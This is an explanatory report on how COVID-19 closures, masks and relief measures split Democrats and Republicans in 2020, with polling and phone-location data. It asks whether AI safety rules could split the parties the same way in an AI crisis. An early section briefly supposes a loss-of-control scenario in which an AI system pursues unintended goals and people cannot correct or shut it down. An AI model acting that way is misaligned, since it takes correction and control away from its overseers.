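# How COVID-19 masks, lockdowns and vaccines split US parties, and whether an AI crisis could do the same

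## What does the comparison between COVID-19 and AI risk claim?

The comparison between COVID-19 and AI risk is an argument about party politics in the United States. COVID-19 reached the country in early 2020 and killed more than a million Americans. Governments responded with stay-at-home orders, school closures, mask rules and, from December 2020, a vaccination campaign. In March 2020 Democratic and Republican leaders both backed the early measures. Within months the parties split over masks and lockdowns, and later over drugs and vaccines.

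Some people who work on the dangers of advanced AI take this as a warning. Their claim about the pandemic has three parts:

1. A safety measure can start with support from both parties.
2. It can lose that support within months.
3. The split can leave the institutions behind the measure damaged, so that people trust them less in the next emergency too.

They add that the same could happen to AI safety rules in an AI crisis, meaning a sudden event or alarm that makes serious harm from AI a leading national issue within days or weeks. Each part of the claim needs its own evidence, because a measure can split the parties while the agency that recommended it keeps its reputation, and an agency can lose trust through its own mistakes without the parties disagreeing.

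In a US health emergency, the president can declare a national emergency and direct federal money and agencies. These agencies include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose guidance states mostly don't have to follow, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs, tests and vaccines may reach patients. Governors and other state and local officials hold most of the power to close businesses, limit gatherings and require masks. School districts usually decide whether to open classrooms, within state limits.

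### AI risk and the wish for support from both parties

In this comparison, AI risk means harm large enough to concern a whole country or the world. One such risk is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people cannot correct it or shut it down. Another is misuse, in which a person or group uses AI to do damage they otherwise could not, such as designing a pathogen. A large accident can happen without a malicious user or a system with its own goals. For example, software that runs part of a power grid could fail unexpectedly, and the failure could spread before operators can stop it. The public also worries about lost jobs, biased decisions and the electricity that data centers use, but those are separate concerns. AI safety rules are measures against the large harms, such as a duty to test a model before release or to report dangerous incidents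 to the government.

Many people in the field want both parties to support such rules, partly because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and one party rarely holds that many. A rule that a president issues alone can be undone after the next election. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes the worst case as one party turning completely against safety measures, which would leave little hope of averting the danger in the long run. The post cites public health as a topic that used to be politically neutral.

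The post also uses a theory from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones to explain how an issue stops being neutral. Usually a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups handles the issue in technical terms and changes policy in small steps. Then a disaster, a scandal or a new moral framing in the press pushes the issue into open party conflict, and policy changes abruptly. The post's example is gun control, which experts treated mainly as a matter of crime prevention until the National Rifle Association shifted its focus in 1977 from hunting and marksmanship to the right to bear arms. On this account, an AI crisis is the kind of event that would push AI into party conflict. However, the writer disclaims any expertise in politicization, and the party split on guns is incomplete, since supporters of both parties still favor some limits, such as barring people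 under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI's threat to human survival, lists politicization as a risk. If views on that threat came to follow party ideology, as views on climate change already did, the quality of the debate could also fall.

Not everyone considers bipartisanship so important. One party can pass a major law alone, as the Democrats did with the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and a faction committed to a cause may fight harder for it than a broad, lukewarm majority would. How bad a partisan split would be depends a good deal on how many safety measures one thinks AI requires. It would matter less to someone who would settle for incident reporting than to someone who wants a halt to development.

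### Where the worry came from

An early statement is the forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, apparently written soon after Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that startled users with hostile replies, in February 2023. The post welcomes the prospect of further scares because they make people take the dangers seriously. Its evidence is limited to two well-known skeptics who had become more worried, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the podcast host Russ Roberts, and it acknowledges that no systematic review was done.

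The writer bases the warning in the post on climate change. Citing a 2013 article by the political scientist Deborah Lynn Guber, the writer says that as evidence and expert opinion converged, half of the American public became more skeptical that humans were causing the warming. The proposed explanation is that people are socially rewarded for sharing the important beliefs of those around them, so arguments that confirm those beliefs come to mind more easily and contrary ones feel unpleasant to think about. The writer concedes that the reasons for the shift remain unclear. But if the explanation is right, a stronger scientific case for AI risk would not by itself prevent a party split. The writer was hopeful because most people held no firm views on catastrophic AI risk, and the views they did hold did not yet follow party lines.

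That post doesn't mention COVID-19. Earlier writing on AI had discussed the pandemic, but for a different purpose. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, written while the disease was still spreading, drew lessons for a world in which advanced AI arrives gradually enough for governments to react. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, written later to cover the whole pandemic, added a prediction that misinformation about AI would spread as soon as AI mattered in politics. It also warned that a field is very hard to think about clearly once it is politicized. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) cited climate and the pandemic as cases in which politicization undermined a collective response, though their own concern was the dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study catastrophic ones.

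*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a post that calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium", attributes much of the partisan split over climate to suspicions that the fossil-fuel lobby planted over decades. The comparison with COVID-19 adds the worry that a split can form much faster. If the COVID-19 account holds up, a measure can lose one party's support in the time it takes a legislature to hold hearings on it.

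The analogy works only if AI rules began roughly where the pandemic measures did, with support in both parties, and there is fair evidence that they did. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) found in a national poll that April that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favored strict government regulation of AI. That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out a ten-year ban on state AI laws. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) found broad support across the parties in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, using a survey of 129 state legislators' offices and bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2% of the offices contacted replied, and the bills dealt with particular uses of AI rather than with catastrophe. The paper's explanation is still useful here. It attributes the agreement to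 AI being so new that neither party had a settled position for its members to follow. Agreement became harder once AI was tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, and once debate moved to stronger kinds of regulation.

### What a gap between the parties can mean

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare report that scholars broadly agree on what partisan sorting is but agree less on what polarization is. Sorting means that people's policy views line up more consistently with their party. The notes define polarization as opinion moving toward the extremes. Stanford Magazine's *Polarization Is Not the Problem* argues that Americans have sorted without polarizing, and that the sorting began at the top.

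In this report, the party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a particular answer or take a particular action, and polarization is growth in that gap over time.

In an invented example, 70% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans support an emergency measure in March. By September, 75% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support it. The gap between the parties has grown by 26 points, from 4 to 30. Support rose by 5 points among Democrats and fell by 21 among Republicans, so the parties polarized, and about four-fifths of the movement was Republican.

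The overall figure wouldn't show most of this. If the two groups are the same size, total support falls from 68% to 60%, and a newspaper could truthfully report that a solid majority still backs the measure. The gap would also be 30 points if Republicans had stayed at 66% and Democrats had risen to 96%, without the measure losing any support. A statement about polarization therefore has to say which party moved. *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* (Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman, 2025) found that the parties have often moved unevenly over the past few decades, with Republicans shifting earlier on some issues.

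A gap can also exist from the start. If Democrats stood at 75% and Republicans at 45% in both March and September, the parties disagreed throughout but did not polarize during the crisis. Such existing gaps matter for AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people's beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow political divides. The 2025 poll on strict regulation had a starting gap of 12 points, even though the pollsters described the parties as agreeing. Most people in both parties can hold the same view even when there is a sizable gap between the parties.

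Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and subtract the score for the other party from the score for the person's own. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, report that the average difference rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016. It rose because people came to dislike the other party more, not because they grew fonder of their own.

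Dislike of the opposing party also affects decisions that have nothing to do with politics. In one experiment that Iyengar and colleagues describe, participants chose between two high-school students for a scholarship. About 80% in each party picked the applicant from their own party, and even when the other applicant had clearly better grades, the chance of choosing that applicant never rose above 30%. People could plausibly be biased in the same way against a health rule they associate with the opposing party. But affective polarization can grow while policy differences shrink, so evidence of hostility does not show that opinion on a measure has moved.

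### The signals and the starting point

Public opinion in a crisis is shaped partly by leader cues, which are public signals from politicians that show supporters what people like them think or do. Examples include a governor putting on a mask at a press conference or a senator taking his off. If supporters copy these signals, a mask can become an identity marker, a behavior or belief that shows which political side a person is on. The issue becomes more charged under a mandate, a legal or employer rule that penalizes or excludes people who refuse a measure. Psychologists use the term reactance for people's resistance when they feel that someone is taking their freedom away.

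High support at the start of a crisis may also be partly a rally effect, a short rise in support for leaders when a national crisis begins. George W. Bush's approval rating, for example, rose from about 50% to about 90% in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such a rise fades, so suppose support for the invented measure falls from 70% and 66% in the two parties to 55% and 51%. The gap is still 4 points, so the measure has become less popular but the parties have not polarized over it.

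It also takes a series of polls, rather than one before a crisis and one after, to tell a lasting split from a temporary one. American University's *Up and Down With… Polarisation?* (2025) sets out two explanations of why American politicians divide over climate change. In the first, beliefs about the climate form part of political identity, and the two sides grow steadily further apart. In the second, politicians widen the divide when a major event draws attention to the subject, and disagreement rises and falls.

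### Reading a real series

Pew Research Center, a polling organization, has asked Americans since 2021 whether AI's growing use in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table shows the share of each party who answered "more concerned", from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). The gap is the Democratic share minus the Republican share, so a negative gap means a larger share of Republicans was concerned.

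| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose steeply in both parties and the gap between them barely changed. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans. Republicans went from being 13 points more concerned than Democrats to 7 points less concerned, so the gap narrowed even though the parties had changed places. The change came mainly from liberal Democrats, whose concern went from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern dropped by 14 points. Moderates in both parties stayed about where they were.

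Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) is based on a survey of 5,023 adults, and a 1-point gap in a sample of that size may be due to chance. In a poll of 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, chance could shift the gap by roughly 6 points either way, so even the 4-point gap in the invented example would be within that range. Pew also counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, and polls that leave them out can find a different gap in the same public.

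The wording of the question matters at least as much. Concern about AI in daily life is a poor measure of opinion on loss of control, because it may mean fear of losing a job or irritation with chatbots. Even within a single survey, the gap between the parties depends on the question. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published during the AI alarm of 2026, most people in both parties thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

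## How united were the parties in March and April 2020?

In March 2020 Democrats and Republicans agreed on most of what the government should do about the virus, but not on how dangerous it was. Congress passed relief laws almost unanimously, governors of both parties told people to stay at home, and majorities of both parties' supporters called the closures necessary. Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about the danger before any of those measures began.

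### From the "new hoax" rally to the federal guidelines

On 28 February, the evening before South Carolina's Democratic primary, President Donald Trump told a rally in North Charleston that Democrats were "politicizing the coronavirus". He said they had already tried to beat him with the Russia investigation and his impeachment, and added, "And this is their new hoax" (American Presidency Project, *Remarks at a "Keep America Great" Rally in Charleston, South Carolina*, 2020). Opponents soon accused him of calling the virus itself a hoax. FactCheck.org, the Washington Post, Snopes and the Associated Press all rejected that reading, according to PolitiFact. A note in Rev's *Donald Trump Charleston, South Carolina Rally Transcript* (2020) leaves open whether he meant the virus, its politicization or the press coverage.

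The transcript supports the fact-checkers. The remark comes directly after the complaint about Democrats, and later in the speech Trump said that the country had to take the virus very seriously. But he also gave supporters reasons to think the alarm was overdone. He compared about 35,000 flu deaths a year with none so far from the coronavirus, and he said the press was in "hysteria mode". Health officials announced the first known American death the next day. By mid-March, 76% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats thought the news media were exaggerating the risks, according to a Pew survey described in Bloomberg News' *Americans Sharply Divided on Virus, Survey Says* (2020). It is hard to say how much of that gap came from Trump, since Republicans had distrusted the press for years.

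Trump changed his tone in March. On 11 March he addressed the nation from the Oval Office and suspended most travel from Europe, and on 13 March he declared a national emergency. On 16 March he issued voluntary federal guidelines for 15 days, asking Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people and to work and study at home if they could. On 24 March he said he hoped to reopen the country by Easter, 12 April, but on 29 March he extended the guidelines to the end of April.

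### The relief votes and the stay-at-home orders

At the rally Trump had also mocked the Democrats for demanding $8.5 billion to fight the virus when he had asked for $2.5 billion, though he said he would take the money. Within a week Congress approved $8.3 billion, with three votes against. It passed three more relief laws by the end of April.

| Law | What it paid for | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
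| Coronavirus Preparedness and Response Supplemental Appropriations Act | $8.3 billion for health agencies, tests and vaccine research | 415–2, 4 March | 96–1, 5 March |
| Families First Coronavirus Response Act | Free testing, paid sick leave, food aid | 363–40, 14 March | 90–8, 18 March |
| CARES Act | About $2 trillion in checks to households, unemployment pay and business loans | Voice vote, 27 March | 96–0, 25 March |
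| Paycheck Protection Program and Health Care Enhancement Act | $484 billion more for small businesses, hospitals and testing | 388–5, 23 April | Voice vote, 21 April |

All 48 votes against the Families First Act came from Republicans. The Senate passed the CARES Act unanimously, but only after Democrats had twice blocked it because they wanted more for hospitals and workers and closer control of a fund for large companies. Still, these were wide margins for an election year. Voters seem to have noticed, as polling by Gallup (2020) found that approval of Congress rose from 22% in early March to 30% in the first half of April, the highest since 2009, with gains among supporters of both parties. However, members of Congress could vote for relief without approving of the closures that had made it necessary.

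Governors ordered the closures. Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, was among the first to close schools statewide, on 12 March. California's Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March, and the Democratic governors of Illinois and New York announced theirs the next day. DeWine issued his on 22 March, and the Republican governors of Indiana and West Virginia issued theirs on 23 March. The Republican governors of Texas, Florida and Georgia waited until around the start of April, by which time about 40 states had an order. The states that never issued one, including Arkansas, Iowa, Nebraska and the Dakotas, all had Republican governors, so even at its height the agreement was weaker on the Republican side.

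### Approval of Trump and of the governors

Trump had a small rally effect. In Gallup's polls, his job approval rose from 44% on 2–13 March to 49% on 13–22 March. It rose from 7% to 13% among Democrats and from 35% to 43% among independents, while Republican approval, already above 90%, had little room to rise. Gallup noted that every president from Franklin Roosevelt to George W. Bush had gained at least 10 points after a comparable national event. By the first half of April, Trump's approval was back to 43% overall and 7% among Democrats. It returned to 49% in the second half of the month, mainly because of independents.

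Opinion of Trump's response to the virus changed more. Gallup found that between mid-March and late April, approval of his handling of the outbreak fell from 27% to 11% among Democrats and from 94% to 91% among Republicans. The party gap grew from 67 points to 80, mostly because of the drop among Democrats.

Governors had much broader support across the parties than Trump did. In a Monmouth University telephone poll of 851 adults on 18–22 March, 76% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans thought their governor had done a good job, while 19% of Democrats and 89% of Republicans thought Trump had. Among people whose governor belonged to the other party, 62% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats were satisfied. Governors still had broad support a month later. Researchers from Northeastern, Harvard and Rutgers surveyed 22,912 people on 17–26 April and found 66% approval for governors' handling of the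 outbreak and 44% for Trump's, as Mediaite's *Trump Has Lower Approval on Coronavirus Response Than Every Single Governor* reported. The three highest scores listed in the Miami Herald's *Americans grade Trump's COVID-19 response worse than every state governor, poll finds* went to two Republicans, DeWine (83%) and Charlie Baker of Massachusetts (80%), and a Democrat, Andy Beshear of Kentucky (81%). According to NPR's *Trump often picks fights with governors, but Americans like them more* (2020), many of the largest gains since before the pandemic went to Democratic governors with whom Trump had quarreled.

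### Agreement on measures, disagreement on danger

Pew Research Center surveyed 11,537 adults on 19–24 March, when schools had closed in most states and the first stay-at-home orders were days old. The figures below come from Pew's *Worries About Coronavirus Surge, as Most Americans Expect a Recession* (2020), except those on schools, which come from a Pew post on the same survey.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
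|---|---|---|---|
| Closing schools has been necessary | 94% | 85% | +9 |
| Closing most businesses has been necessary | 81% | 61% | +20 |
| The virus is a major threat to the population's health | 78% | 52% | +26 |
| Public health officials are doing a good or excellent job | 74% | 84% | −10 |
| State elected officials are doing a good or excellent job | 69% | 72% | −3 |
| Trump is doing a good or excellent job | 18% | 83% | −65 |

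Republicans thought better of the CDC and other health officials than Democrats did. They also accepted the closures, though with less conviction than Democrats did. A bare majority of Republicans agreed with most Democrats about how dangerous the virus was.

That gap already existed in Pew's survey of 10–16 March, when 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans called the virus a major threat to the population's health, as ABC7 Chicago's *Democrats more worried than Republicans about virus, but all concerned* reported. The share then rose by 19 points in each party in little more than a week, so the gap stayed at 26 points. In another series, the gap narrowed. The Japan Times (2020) reported that in early March more than 40% of Republicans were "not concerned at all" about an outbreak in their area, compared with under 5% of Democrats. By 21 March the figures were 18% and 2%, and the article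 suggested that the two sides might be heading toward a common understanding. Both series can be right, because many Republicans who had dismissed the virus began to worry a little, while many Democrats who had worried a little became alarmed.

The size of the gap between the parties depended on how much worry a pollster asked about. *Fear, Frustration, and Faith* (Cox, Clemence and Bowman, 2020) reported that in a March survey by the Survey Center on American Life, 79% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans were at least somewhat worried that they or a close relative would catch the virus, a gap of 16 points. When Monmouth counted only people who were "very concerned" about serious illness in the family, the gap was 34 points (58% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). The parties hardly differed on the spread of infectious disease in general, according to the Pew polling behind Axios' *Parties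 still divided on climate change, agree on coronavirus* (2020), so their disagreement was over this particular outbreak.

### The survey of 20–23 March

One possible explanation is that the virus reached large, mostly Democratic cities first, so Democrats were reacting to what was around them. In *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021) tested this with a survey of 3,000 adults, run by the polling company YouGov on 20–23 March. They asked 38 questions about behavior, worries and policy, and compared Democrats' and Republicans' answers after adjusting for age, gender, race, marital status, education, income, state and how urban the person's county was.

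Democrats had changed their behavior more than Republicans. After the adjustments, they were 19 points more likely to have looked for information about the virus, 17 points more likely to have avoided contact with other people, and 12 points more likely to have avoided gatherings or quarantined themselves. The gaps were 9 points for washing hands more often, 8 for buying sanitizer and 6 for changing travel plans. Only doctor visits did not differ by party. Most of these gaps were larger than those between people earning $150,000 and $50,000, or between college and high-school graduates, although income mattered more for travel plans.

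The parties differed on some policies but not others. Democrats were more willing to cancel public events and more supportive of paid sick leave and public payment for tests and treatment. Paid sick leave and payment for tests and treatment were the main parts of the Families First Act, the one relief law that drew sizable Republican opposition. Republicans were more supportive of restricting international travel and delaying elections. The researchers found no difference by party on limits to domestic travel, help for firms or whether states should take the lead.

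They then looked for explanations other than party. The differences remained when they adjusted for local cases and deaths, and also when they adjusted for right-wing news sources and for the number of restrictions in the respondent's town. They also ran a lasso regression, which picks out the variables that best predict an answer and discards the rest. It selected being a Democrat as a predictor for 31 of the 38 questions, and having finished only high school, the next most frequent predictor, for 17.

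Gadarian and colleagues conclude that the partisan differences were "entrenched from the earliest days of the pandemic". Their survey is good evidence that the differences appeared early, but four days of interviews cannot show that they were entrenched, especially in a month when Pew's figures show opinion moving fast. Respondents also reported their own behavior, and the researchers concede that Democrats may have exaggerated their caution and Republicans understated theirs. They do not claim that party caused the differences. The parties also had a good deal of behavior in common. Since 77% of the whole sample were avoiding gatherings, a 12-point gap almost certainly means that a majority in both parties were doing so.

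### The first protests, and how long the agreement lasted

Small protests against the orders began in the second week of April, including one at the statehouse in Ohio, where the governor was a Republican. The first large one came on 15 April, when thousands of people, many in their cars, blocked the streets around the Michigan Capitol to oppose Democratic governor Gretchen Whitmer's order. On 16 April Trump gave governors a plan for easing the restrictions in stages. The next day he posted "LIBERATE MINNESOTA!", "LIBERATE MICHIGAN!" and "LIBERATE VIRGINIA", and said gun rights in Virginia were under siege. All three states had Democratic governors. But on 22 April he said he strongly disagreed with Republican governor Brian Kemp's plan to reopen gyms and hair salons in Georgia. The federal guidelines lapsed on 30 April, and that day armed protesters entered the Michigan Capitol.

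Republicans had divided over reopening before the "LIBERATE" posts. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Say Trump Was Too Slow in Initial Response* (2020), published on 16 April from a survey of 4,917 adults, found that 81% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans worried more that states would lift restrictions too quickly than not quickly enough. The posts cannot explain that 30-point gap, which was not wholly new. When the Survey Center on American Life (2020) asked people in March to choose between public safety and letting businesses reopen, 93% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans chose safety, also a gap of 30 points. Most Republicans had accepted the closures as necessary at the time, but many were less willing to continue them.

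The agreement ended at different times for different measures:

- **Relief spending** kept its support for about seven weeks, from the first vote on 4 March to the fourth law on 24 April. The next large bill passed the House on 15 May by 208 to 199, almost on party lines.
- **Closures and stay-at-home orders** had majority support in both parties for roughly a month. By mid-April Republicans were evenly split on when to lift them. The Republican governors of South Carolina and Georgia began reopening shortly afterwards, though Colorado's Democratic governor also relaxed his order before the month was out.
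- **Approval of governors** lasted longest. Monmouth University (2020) found no decline in their ratings until June, whereas Trump's had begun to slip almost at once.
- **The danger of the virus** never had a bipartisan phase. In a Pew survey published in May, 82% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans called it a major threat to public health, as The Jerusalem Post reported. The gap had grown from 26 points in late March to 39, with Republicans down 9 points and Democrats up 4.

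## How quickly did masks and lockdowns divide people?

Democrats and Republicans began to behave differently in March 2020, but the differences were small at first. In a survey on 4–7 April, around when Americans were staying at home most, strong Democrats said they had cut their contact with other people by 72% and strong Republicans by 68%. Over the next year the parties moved much further apart on staying at home. The party gap on masks was already about 17 points when pollsters began asking about them. It rose and fell during 2020 and became very wide only in 2021, after vaccines had made masks less necessary.

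### Mask use by party

Until April 2020, federal health officials advised healthy people against wearing masks in public. On 29 February the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying them, saying that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. On 3 April the CDC reversed its advice and recommended cloth face coverings in places such as grocery stores. Trump announced the change himself, stressed that it was voluntary and said he didn't expect to wear one. Critics of the CDC still bring up the reversal. Because of the earlier advice, few people in either party wore masks before April, so there is hardly a partisan gap in mask-wearing to measure before then.

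*When can individual partisanship be tempered?* (Canes-Wrone, Rothwell and Makridis, 2026) tracks mask use by party from March 2020 to September 2021. It analyzes 164,327 answers from 54,216 adults in Gallup's panel, a standing group of about 100,000 adults whom Gallup recruited at random. More than 40,000 of the respondents answered at least twice, so the paper can follow changes in the same people.

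Gallup asked people whether they had worn a mask outside their home in the past seven days. In the first month of the survey question, Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to say yes, after adjusting for personal traits, local cases and state rules. The gap grew in May and June, then fell to about 17 points or less and stayed there until the spring of 2021. Without the adjustments, the gap ranged from 14 to 29 points before March 2021.

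Gallup's question counts anyone who wore a mask even once, such as to get into a pharmacy. Pew Research Center asked whether people had worn a mask in stores all or most of the time over the past month. In early June 2020, 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said they had. By August the figures were 92% and 76%. Republican use rose faster than Democratic use, which had less room to rise, so the gap shrank from 23 points to 16 during a summer of loud argument about masks. Rules probably explain part of this, since many states and large chains such as Walmart began requiring masks in July. A shopper who wore a mask because the store required it may have resented it, so the figures don't show that Republicans had come to approve of masks.

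According to Canes-Wrone and colleagues, Baxter-King and colleagues also found a fairly steady gap in mask use through 2020, with Republicans wearing masks less in more conservative areas.

The gap then widened to between 42 and 50 points by the summer of 2021. After vaccination, Democrats were about 10 points more likely to wear a mask than before, while Republicans were about 7 points less likely. Canes-Wrone and colleagues argue that because masks are cheap and visible, the wish to show one's side counts for more when the medical reason for wearing one weakens. They also offer a more practical explanation for the increase among Democrats. Vaccinated people were going out more, which gave them more occasions to wear a mask and more exposure to infection.

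### What phone locations show about staying at home

Phone-location records don't depend on people reporting their own behavior accurately. Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, used data that the company SafeGraph collected from about 45 million mobile devices. The data count visits to restaurants, stores, movie theaters, hospitals and other public places. The researchers totaled each county's weekly visits from 27 January to 12 July 2020 and measured the county's politics by Trump's share of its 2016 vote.

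In February, Republican and Democratic counties showed no significant difference in how their visits changed. A gap opened in March, while leaders of both parties still supported the closures, and it lasted at least until July. To measure it, the researchers fitted this equation:

log(visits) = α × Trump's vote share + county effect + week effect + controls

The county effect removes each county's usual level of visits, and the week effect removes changes common to the whole country. With these removed, α measures the link between a county's politics and the change in its visits. The researchers estimated α separately for each week.

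Trump won 41% of the vote in a county at the 10th percentile of his vote share and 81% in one at the 90th. In the week of 6 April, α was 0.292. Multiplying that by the difference in vote share, 0.394, gives about 11.5% more visits in the more Republican county. The gap was widest in the week of 11 May, when α was 0.386 and the difference in visits was 15.2%.

These percentages apply only to the visits people were still making, so they make the gap look larger than it was. By the week of 6 April, visits had fallen 64% from late January, so a difference of 11.5% amounted to about 4 visits for every 100 made in late January. By the week of 11 May, about 50 of every 100 visits remained, and the difference had grown to between 7 and 8. The gap nearly doubled in five weeks because Republican counties returned to public places faster as visits rose overall. Allcott and colleagues calculate that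 the gap equaled 6.5% of the total fall in visits in April and 15% in May, so most of the change in behavior took place in both kinds of county.

Gollwitzer and colleagues (2020) used location data from about 15 million phones a day between March and May. They reported 14% less distancing in counties that had voted for Trump than in those that had voted for Hillary Clinton. That figure is a share of the distancing, so it is most comparable to the 6.5% and 15% above, and the two studies roughly agree. They also found that the gap grew over time, and they linked it to faster growth in infections and deaths in the Trump counties. However, a review on a Johns Hopkins site, *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, advised caution because partisanship, distancing and other important variables were hard to measure.

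### The survey series

Location data describe whole counties, and a Republican county includes Democrats, but surveys can link party to individuals. Clinton, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Partisan Pandemic*, analyzed nearly 500,000 survey responses collected daily between 4 March and 6 June. For the final version, they used a larger dataset, *How partisanship and public health concerns affect individuals’ social mobility during COVID-19*. Between 4 April and 10 September, they interviewed 1,135,638 people selected at random on the SurveyMonkey platform.

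Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers discover strong correlation between partisanship and social mobility* (2020) compares how well party and COVID-19 cases and deaths in people's communities explained whether they stayed at home. Party explained more, and its influence grew over the period, especially among Republicans, who became less willing to stay home. The sample is large enough to follow opinion day by day, but SurveyMonkey's users are not necessarily typical of the country. The article also describes the parties as similarly concerned in the first month, which fits poorly with Pew's 26-point gap over the danger of the virus in March.

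In the Gallup panel, Democrats were 6 points more likely than Republicans in March 2020 to say they had mostly or completely isolated themselves from other households. A year later they were 26 points more likely, after the same kinds of adjustment as for masks. The gap then narrowed quickly, mostly because Democrats began to see people again, and by September 2021 it was back to about its March 2020 size.

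The table compares the main survey results for 2020. The reduced-contact figures are average reductions among strong partisans, and the other rows show the share of each party that gave the answer.

| Measure | Date in 2020 | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Who moved since the last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus is a major threat to public health (Pew) | 10–16 March | 59% | 33% | +26 | First reading |
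| | 19–24 March | 78% | 52% | +26 | Both up 19 |
| | Published in May | 82% | 43% | +39 | Democrats up 4, Republicans down 9 |
| Reduction in contact with others (Allcott and colleagues) | 4–7 April | 72% | 68% | +4 | Single reading |
| Worried more about lifting restrictions too quickly (Pew) | Published in April | 81% | 51% | +30 | Single reading |
| Wore a mask in stores all or most of the time (Pew) | June | 76% | 53% | +23 | First reading |
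| | August | 92% | 76% | +16 | Democrats up 16, Republicans up 23 |

In April, Democrats and Republicans differed much more on when to lift the restrictions than on how much they had cut their own contact with others. Allcott and colleagues found a similar contrast between beliefs and behavior in their April survey of 2,000 people. Strong Democrats estimated a 61% chance of catching the virus within a month without any distancing, compared with 50% among strong Republicans. Strong Democrats also predicted about 231,000 new cases in April, while strong Republicans predicted about 174,000.

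The researchers checked whether people gave such answers just to support their own party. They offered about half of the respondents a chance to win up to $100 for accurately predicting the number of cases. Payment narrowed the gap between the parties on an openly political question, as it had in earlier research. The researchers found no evidence that it narrowed the gap in predicted cases, so Democrats and Republicans probably believed what they said.

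### Density, cases, jobs and state orders

Early outbreaks in mostly Democratic cities gave people there more reason to stay home. Democratic states also issued lockdown orders earlier, and office workers, unlike farm or warehouse workers, could often work from home. Any of these differences could produce a party gap even if people paid no attention to politics.

State orders explain little of the partisan gap. When Allcott and colleagues compared only counties in the same state in the same week, which removes the effect of any statewide rule, the gap shrank only slightly. Gollwitzer and colleagues also found that the gap persisted while stay-at-home orders were in force.

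Local conditions explain more of the gap. Allcott and colleagues added controls for population density, confirmed cases and deaths, the share of people over 65, income, race, education, public-transport use and weather, and let each factor's influence vary from week to week. The gap shrank more substantially but remained significant, and the 11.5% and 15.2% figures are what was left after all these controls. They also ran the same analysis on 2019 data and found no similar gap, so Republican counties did not simply go out more every spring. Confirmed cases are an imperfect guide to local danger because testing was scarce in the early months. But according to Brookings' *Politics is wrecking America's pandemic response*, party gaps persisted after the heaviest burden of disease moved in the summer of 2020 from counties that had voted for Clinton to counties that had voted for Trump. If people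 had been responding only to local danger, the gaps should have narrowed or reversed.

Differences in jobs probably account for little of the party gap in movement, although county averages can't show whether a particular person could work from home. Allcott and colleagues controlled for the mix of occupations in each county and found the gap on weekends as well as weekdays. It was largest for restaurants, hotels, entertainment and stores. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) found no party gap in overall movement before the pandemic and one that grew quickly at its start, mostly because of trips unrelated to work, which people have more choice about. In the Gallup panel, Democrats were only about 2 points more likely than Republicans to be working remotely in May 2020.

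Clinton and colleagues avoided the problem of county averages by surveying individuals and accounting for local cases and deaths, as Gadarian and colleagues did in their March survey. Allcott and colleagues compared respondents within the same county, where density, cases and official rules are largely the same, and found similar party gaps. That comparison is less precise because more than a fifth of the respondents were the only ones from their county. None of these studies can rule out that Democrats and Republicans differ in some other way, such as a general willingness to take risks, that would affect behavior even without a party dispute over the virus.

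### How large the party effect was

Several researchers found a smaller or less consistent effect. *The Emergent Partisan Gap in Social Distancing*, by the progressive polling group Data for Progress, argued that Democrats and Republicans both widely practiced distancing in April 2020 and that a gap began to reappear only in May. Canes-Wrone and colleagues cite a similar finding by Graham and Singh, that isolating, masking and working from home grew at similar rates in both parties in March and April. The parties could have changed at similar rates and still have differed from the start, as the first Gallup readings on masks suggest they did. Similar growth is harder to reconcile with the phone data, in which the gap was already growing in March.

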